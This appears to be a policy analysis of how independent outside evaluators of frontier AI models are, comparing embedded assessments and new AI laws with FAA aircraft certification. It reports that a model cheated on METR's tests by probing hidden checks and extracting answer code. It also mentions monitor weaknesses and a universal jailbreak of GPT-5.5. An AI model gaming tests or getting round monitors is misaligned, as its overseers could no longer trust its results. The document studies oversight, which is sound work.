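Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or might like to. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

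Accountants call these ties a familiarity threat, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing the problem. But a rule that excluded everyone with friends at a developer would leave few competent evaluators, and former employees can also be a company's harshest critics. A pending job offer is more clearly a problem, because the evaluator has something definite to lose.

An evaluator that owned shares in a developer would have a direct stake in the result of its evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. There are also cases in which a developer owns part of an evaluator.

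Evaluators' most indirect tie to developers is through donors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced the funding of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants stronger independent testing. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were funded by gifts from oil investors.

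Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions. That is a fair point about whether evaluators appear independent. He borrows METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". His evidence doesn't show that a donor has ever changed a result. It is also unclear which way a donor would push, because many people give to AI safety groups out of fear of AI, and they might welcome an alarming report about a company whose shares they own.

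### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most of these channels appear in METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

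METR called its access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. This included measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a calculation that included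 models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been understated, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The public evidence leaves open both a speed-up of 1.1, which would barely matter, and one of 2.9, which would be among the most important facts about the industry. METR's confidence in a figure near two must therefore come partly from evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz reads the report as implying that METR has a stronger case than it could publish.

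Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This seems reasonable, since a list of what slows Anthropic down would be valuable to a rival, and speeding up the whole industry could itself be dangerous. But the same reason applies to nearly all the evidence about how fast a company is improving, because most of that evidence also reveals the methods it uses to improve.

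METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redactions. It did so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said it could share its highest-level conclusions freely. A reader therefore knows how much to take on trust, which readers of a system card usually don't. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

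Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion, so there was no bad result to suppress. Still, the company being assessed had removed a question from the assessment, and outsiders know this only because METR disclosed it.

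One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Declining the offer removes some of the suspicion. A stricter policy would have taken the person off the project when the talks began, but that would have been a considerable loss for such a small team.

It is unclear whether a captured evaluator would have favored a high or a low figure. A high figure suggests danger, and it brought Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving twice as fast as it used to. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so its expectations don't explain the result either.

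While the assessment was under way, Anthropic changed its terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and on October 15 the company said it had begun doing so with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. The older terms, including the veto, still applied to the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which came out five days after the company's announcement.

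Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for such a role and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second objection is stronger, because Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol report

METR had worked under weaker terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in 2026. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report before publication. In return, OpenAI provided both the finished model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire.

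METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The attempt largely failed because Sol kept cheating. In some tasks it exploited flaws in the test to learn about hidden checks on its work, and in one it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

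The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it. OpenAI therefore supplied some of the evidence for a reassuring conclusion about its own model and also approved the text that announced it.

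METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was only a check for confidential material. METR also said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result of the review, and that it could freely publish anything based only on information that was now public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It defended the arrangement as a useful way to test methods before anyone built a more formal system.

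The published report supports METR's account, because OpenAI approved it even though it described the company's model as prone to cheating and to concealing misbehaviour. But one approval doesn't show whether OpenAI would have approved a report with worse findings. Under the later terms with Anthropic, METR could at least tell the public if something important was missing.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

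In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. The leaders of several other developers also called for embedded evaluators that month.

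The AI Evaluator Forum responded within a week with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which tried to define embedded evaluation before companies could weaken the idea. The Forum asked companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from customers' sensitive data, as well as full editorial control and prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. Under these conditions, companies could redact reports only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. More than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run or work for organisations that would embed evaluators, so they had a stake in the terms.

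On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Their tasks and terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
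| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

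The clearest comparison with Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. A few of its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's responses, but its announcement makes no similar promise about rejected staff.

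Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions have meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious restriction. Evaluators have asked to work inside companies largely because unreleased models can be dangerous. If Transluce finds that an unreleased OpenAI model deceives its users, it can tell OpenAI's leaders and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete findings. It can't tell anybody else until OpenAI releases the model, and possibly not then. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers and may well act on a warning, but nobody outside could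 check whether it had.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's terms are closer to what evaluators wanted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

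The rule about conversations is more unusual. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means, such as logs. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an awkward fact out of the report, at least when the only evidence is what someone said. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings.

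Apollo calls such provisions "meta-transparency" rights. In theory, companies are under pressure to disclose information because readers hold silence against them. These rights restore some of that pressure by letting readers know when OpenAI has refused to confirm a fact. Readers still can't be sure what a refusal means, since the company may have had a legitimate secret to protect.

Participants and critics disagree about how good the arrangement is. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but he says the terms clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible and suspects that OpenAI was backing away from Altman's stronger pledge. He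 also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI can reply that this is a first phase. It and Transluce plan to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders work on a company's most valuable systems.

Early signs are mixed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo was able to complain in public while the pilot was still running, which counts in favour of the pilot's terms. But an inconclusive result would suit OpenAI better than a damaging one, and OpenAI controls the access that may determine which result Apollo reaches.

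Goodfire has the most complicated relationship with OpenAI. It studies how AI models work internally, and its findings are meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI could try again to buy the company.

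Anthropic has engaged METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Accenture formed a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to businesses, which raises a similar question about its independence. The Forum's letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

### The AEF-1 standard and its critics

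The Forum had already written a standard for evaluators, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It includes a checklist in which evaluators record the conditions they worked under. METR used AEF-1 for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it for its OpenAI pilot.

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's funding, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that AEF-1 ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields and leaves gaps that ordinary journal policies close.

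His most persuasive criticism is about employment. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples involving METR. METR's assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" on the employment question even though one evaluator had been in job talks with the company. A researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omitted the earlier job.

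A broader clause in the standard requires an evaluator to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer or a recent job would plainly qualify. In the Anthropic case, METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, so the public did find out. The gap is therefore in the specific question, and Bak-Coleman says only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch such conflicts. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, as the Frontier Risk Report suggests. Adding a period of two or four years to the question would take almost no effort.

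A second criticism is that AEF-1 doesn't forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the competitor might gain from a harsh report. The rule against having had organisational or financial control over the evaluator applies only to the developer under assessment. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not rule out the assessment.

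Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake would probably have little influence on Goodfire's findings, and OpenAI, which has the most to fear from a hostile assessor, chose it anyway. AEF-1's wording is still worth fixing. Professional bodies for heart specialists in the United States treat ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant, and members with such ties may discuss the recommendations affected but not vote on them. The Forum's own letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point, because it says that embedded evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by any frontier AI company, with no exception for rivals.

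AEF-1 is also weak on family ties. It has a provision on shares held by a spouse, but Bak-Coleman describes an evaluator who gives shares in the developer to his sister, and no specific item in the checklist would reveal the gift. The general clause might cover this too, if the evaluator chose to read it that way. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Asking evaluators to list their major donors and those donors' known AI holdings would be a modest addition, though a small nonprofit may not know what its donors own.

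His last objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with the conflict of interest created by an evaluator's hope of future access. He is right, but no disclosure rule could, because every evaluator that wants to be invited back has this conflict. In its letter, the Forum goes a little further by asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but neither would require a developer to give the evaluator access again.

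Bak-Coleman overreaches when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured", because evaluators have criticized developers who gave them access. METR faulted the argument in Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it questioned whether the company was really below its early-warning threshold. This record is skewed, because it contains only evaluators whom developers let in and only reports that became public, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that evaluators serve the developers they evaluate.

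### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A rival has the right expertise and enough computing power, and it doesn't need the other company's money. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic also said that comparing approaches is useful because designers of such tests face so many choices that no single team can explore them all.

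The models that reason at length before answering generally resisted attempts to get around their safeguards. In Anthropic's own tests, OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent that finding, so it deserves more weight than it would if OpenAI had reported it. Anthropic was more worried by some of OpenAI's other models, including GPT-4o, which were more willing to go along with misuse. That finding favors Anthropic, so it needs more support, although it may also be true.

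A developer that evaluates a rival's product also has conflicts of interest. It gains customers if the rival looks dangerous, which is a reason to exaggerate. When two developers evaluate each other, though, each knows that the other will also publish its findings, so both may prefer to be polite. They also share an interest in persuading the public and lawmakers that the industry can check itself. The first incentive encourages harsher findings and the other two encourage milder ones, but they won't necessarily cancel out.

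Anthropic also had leverage over OpenAI because it controlled access to Claude. That same summer, it withdrew OpenAI's general access, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. OpenAI's continued testing of Claude therefore depended on Anthropic's permission.

### What developers do with the findings

An evaluator that depends on a developer can still do some good if the developer acts on the evaluator's findings. METR and the safety lab Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this. An evaluator needs access to find a fault, and needs access again to check whether the developer has fixed it.

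Anthropic may also have responded to criticism from METR. Its threshold for a twofold speed-up took effect in July 2026, two months after METR criticised the company for overlooking that kind of danger. But Anthropic could already have been planning the change, and any explanation it gave would be subject to the same conflict of interest as the rest of its safety evidence.

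## Who decides on release: aircraft certification and AI law

None of the outside evaluators who test AI models can stop a developer from releasing one. Aviation is stricter, because a manufacturer can't put a new type of airliner into service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA makes the final decision, but it lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, so the company helps judge the evidence it produces.

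### Employees who act for the regulator

US law allows the FAA to delegate inspections, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people and organisations, which the FAA calls designees. Some designees work for the company whose products they check. A large manufacturer such as Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization, under a programme that dates from 2005. A unit of its own employees, often called authorised representatives, makes findings on the FAA's behalf.

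Suppose Boeing wants approval for a new flight-control system. FAA regulations set the standard the system has to meet. Boeing's engineers design the system, test it and write up the results. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA then reviews the results and decides whether the system complies. The FAA supervises the unit that does these reviews and can keep any part of the work for its own engineers.

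The FAA says it lacks the resources to do everything itself as the industry grows. Leaving routine tasks to designees lets it concentrate on safety-critical questions and new technology. It also wants to use what manufacturers know about their own products. That reason goes back to the 1950s, when the agency first delegated powers to whole companies, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). AI developers similarly cite their knowledge of their own models when they defend testing them.

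In 2017, while Boeing was bringing the 737 MAX into service, unions representing FAA staff disputed the point about resources. In *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, they accused managers of making inaccurate statements about it and warned that safety could suffer if FAA engineers lost their direct role in certification. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but they also gave managers evidence of faults in the existing system.

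### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. In each crash, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing let the software act on a reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors and did not tell pilots that the software existed.

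By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Delegation was supposed to let the FAA's engineers focus on new and safety-critical technology. MCAS was both, but neither Boeing nor the FAA classified it as safety-critical.

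The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes minutes of a June 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the committee's staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

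The committee's staff also found that Boeing had not disclosed a worrying test result. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

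Some representatives saw the danger. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, which is roughly what happened in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surfaces at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the redesign's approval. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at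 FAA* (2021) reports a separate finding by the government's inspector general for transportation that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on its changes to MCAS.

Authorised representatives worked under commercial pressure. Boeing surveyed them in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, and the programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. After the first flight, Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

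Several FAA officials also described cases in which managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 43% of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much to industry. The committee's staff called the result regulatory capture.

Democratic staff wrote that report, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions on the main points in 2021. The inspector general found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's system did not ensure that the representatives were adequately independent.

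The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an investigation limited to rule violations would have missed much of what went wrong. FAA engineers might not have caught the flaw even if they had done the work themselves, and poor maintenance may have contributed to the Lion Air crash. The FAA could refuse to certify the MAX at any time, but this power did little good because the people who knew about the danger worked for Boeing. The FDA had the same problem with Vioxx.

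### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave more protection to employees who act for the FAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on these employees or give them work unrelated to certification. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*.

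Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must directly approve any employee whom a manufacturer has selected for this work since January 2022. It must also appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with these employees throughout certification, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Manufacturers must comprehensively analyse the safety of design changes and run formal systems for managing safety risks.

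These rules mainly address what accountants call intimidation. They might have helped in 2016 by giving a representative with concerns about MCAS a safety adviser at the FAA to consult. They do much less about self-interest, because the manufacturer still pays the representatives and decides whether to promote them.

The act also required an outside review of Boeing. FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* records that the agency appointed the reviewers in January 2023 and that they reported in February 2024. A few weeks before the report, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The fault was in production, not in the certified design, but the accident suggested that the reform had not fixed Boeing's wider safety problems.

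The FAA can take delegated powers back, as it did with Boeing's final check on each finished aircraft. It took over these checks for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did them in alternate weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume all the checks.

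The alternating weeks were a sensible test of whether Boeing's inspectors were lenient. A regulator could copy it for AI by running the same safety tests as the developer on successive versions of a model and comparing the results. The FAA's comparison was limited because Boeing knew about it, so its inspectors had every reason to be strict. Checking that a finished plane matches an approved design is also more routine than judging whether a new design is safe, which is closer to what AI testers do.

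Even before the reform, Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, whereas an AI developer's testers usually answer only to their employer. No regulator approves their appointment or can take the work away from them if they do it badly.

### Who checks what under the AI laws

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for the largest AI developers. The table shows how these rules divide the work, with US aircraft certification for comparison.

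| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | Who chooses and pays the checker | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | State officials receive reports, with no compulsory audit | No auditor to choose; the state pays its own staff | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The developer | State officials receive reports, with no compulsory audit | No auditor to choose; the state's own staff handle the reports | No |
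| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; annual audits from 2028 | The developer | An outside auditor | The developer | Not on safety grounds |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under an AI Act already in force | The developer and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators and the EU's AI Office | The developer for the evaluators; the EU for its own office | Not in advance, but the European Commission can act under the AI Act |
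| US aircraft certification | In force | The manufacturer | The FAA and its designees | The manufacturer employs many designees; the FAA approves them | Yes, the FAA |

The three state laws are very similar apart from the Illinois audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and send risk assessments and reports of serious incidents to state officials. New York has already opened registration for the developers its act covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

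These duties give the public more information and make it risky for a developer to ignore its own promises. But the developer still writes the framework, runs the tests and decides on release. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

California may go further. In September its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws creating a registry of AI evaluators and setting standards for private verification organisations. He also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for audits (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

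### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

Under the act's short definition of independence, a developer "shall not retain a third party" if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer can pay its auditor, but it may not make "any payment or the amount of any payment" depend on what the audit finds. This rule resembles the 2008 agreement that made bond issuers pay a rating agency regardless of the rating it gave.

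The act doesn't define "financial interest". If the term covers only ownership, the act would have allowed Arthur Andersen to audit Enron while selling it $27 million of consulting in a year. A court could read the term more broadly, but it could hardly include the audit fee, which the act expressly allows. The act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, require a cooling-off period, or make developers change auditors. An auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't specify which conflicts should disqualify anyone.

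While the bill was going through the legislature, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the job, and the final act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts on the safety of advanced models. The trade group TechNet still objected that private companies would be making highly subjective judgements.

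The scope of the audit may matter more than the identity of the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer wrote a framework, followed it and reported honestly. Because the developer sets the thresholds in the framework, an auditor could find full compliance even if the framework requires too little.

Such promises can be loose, as those about outside testing show. The act requires a developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes existing policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible". A developer could probably skip outside testing of a particular model without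 breaking a promise of that kind, if it decided the testing was not appropriate.

The act's main improvement on voluntary evaluation is that auditors will have a legal right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The developer can make them work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, but it can't simply narrow the project, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did with its pilot.

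The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. It may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security or public safety, and must generally describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state also receives only a redacted copy, which is odd because officials could have received the full version in confidence, as the FDA does with drug trials.

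Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties in court, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer's framework requires a test that would delay a launch by ten days, and the model would earn $3 million a day, skipping the test would bring in $30 million and risk a fine of $1 million. An auditor's public criticism might cost the developer more than the fine, which is another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

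Illinois will also require large developers to register from January 2027 before they develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in the state. Registration is very different from a safety licence, since the filing mostly covers ownership and contact details and the usual penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Developers will share the cost of administering the act through compulsory fees, much as listed companies pay for the board that oversees auditors. The fees fund state officials without letting developers choose them, but the state did not use this arrangement for the auditors.

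### The EU code

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Those who sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess severe risks and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's rule on outside testing, which requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

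The code goes further than Illinois in one respect, because it calls for outsiders to test the model itself, while the Illinois auditors check whether a developer followed its rules. But a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The developer decides, at least initially, whether its model is safe enough for the first exception, and it also chooses the evaluators.

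The AI Act gives the Commission powers that no US state has. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission would normally act after the model was in use. That may be soon enough if the company can switch off a harmful model, but it would be too late if anyone could download the model's weights or if the model had already helped someone build a weapon.

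### Government testers and GPT-5.5

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models at public expense. They don't need developers' fees, and developers don't choose them. But for most models, they can test before release only if the developer voluntarily gives them access.

Both bodies publish some of their findings. In 2024 they reported jointly on early versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without permission because anyone can download them. Public funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since a US agency has its own interest when it assesses Chinese competitors.

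In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after the British institute had tested it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute rated the model the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep most users from accessing these abilities.

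The institute also tested the safeguards, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around them across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the government institute could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards now worked.

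OpenAI may well have been right. It also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts, so someone who jailbroke the model could still have been caught. But the institute's first successful attack had taken only six hours, so a second attempt would probably not have delayed the launch for long. Shakeel Hashim concluded in his article that no developer should make this decision itself. The episode gives that view some support, because the institute had found a serious weakness but had no power to make OpenAI wait for a second test.

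Government testers also depend on politicians. According to press reports cited by Transformer, the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but changed its mind while he was joining. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself. One official told Curi that companies worried about their models were free to slow them down. A developer that did so alone would lose business to its rivals, which is why several developers have made their safety promises conditional on what competitors do.

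### Proposals in Congress

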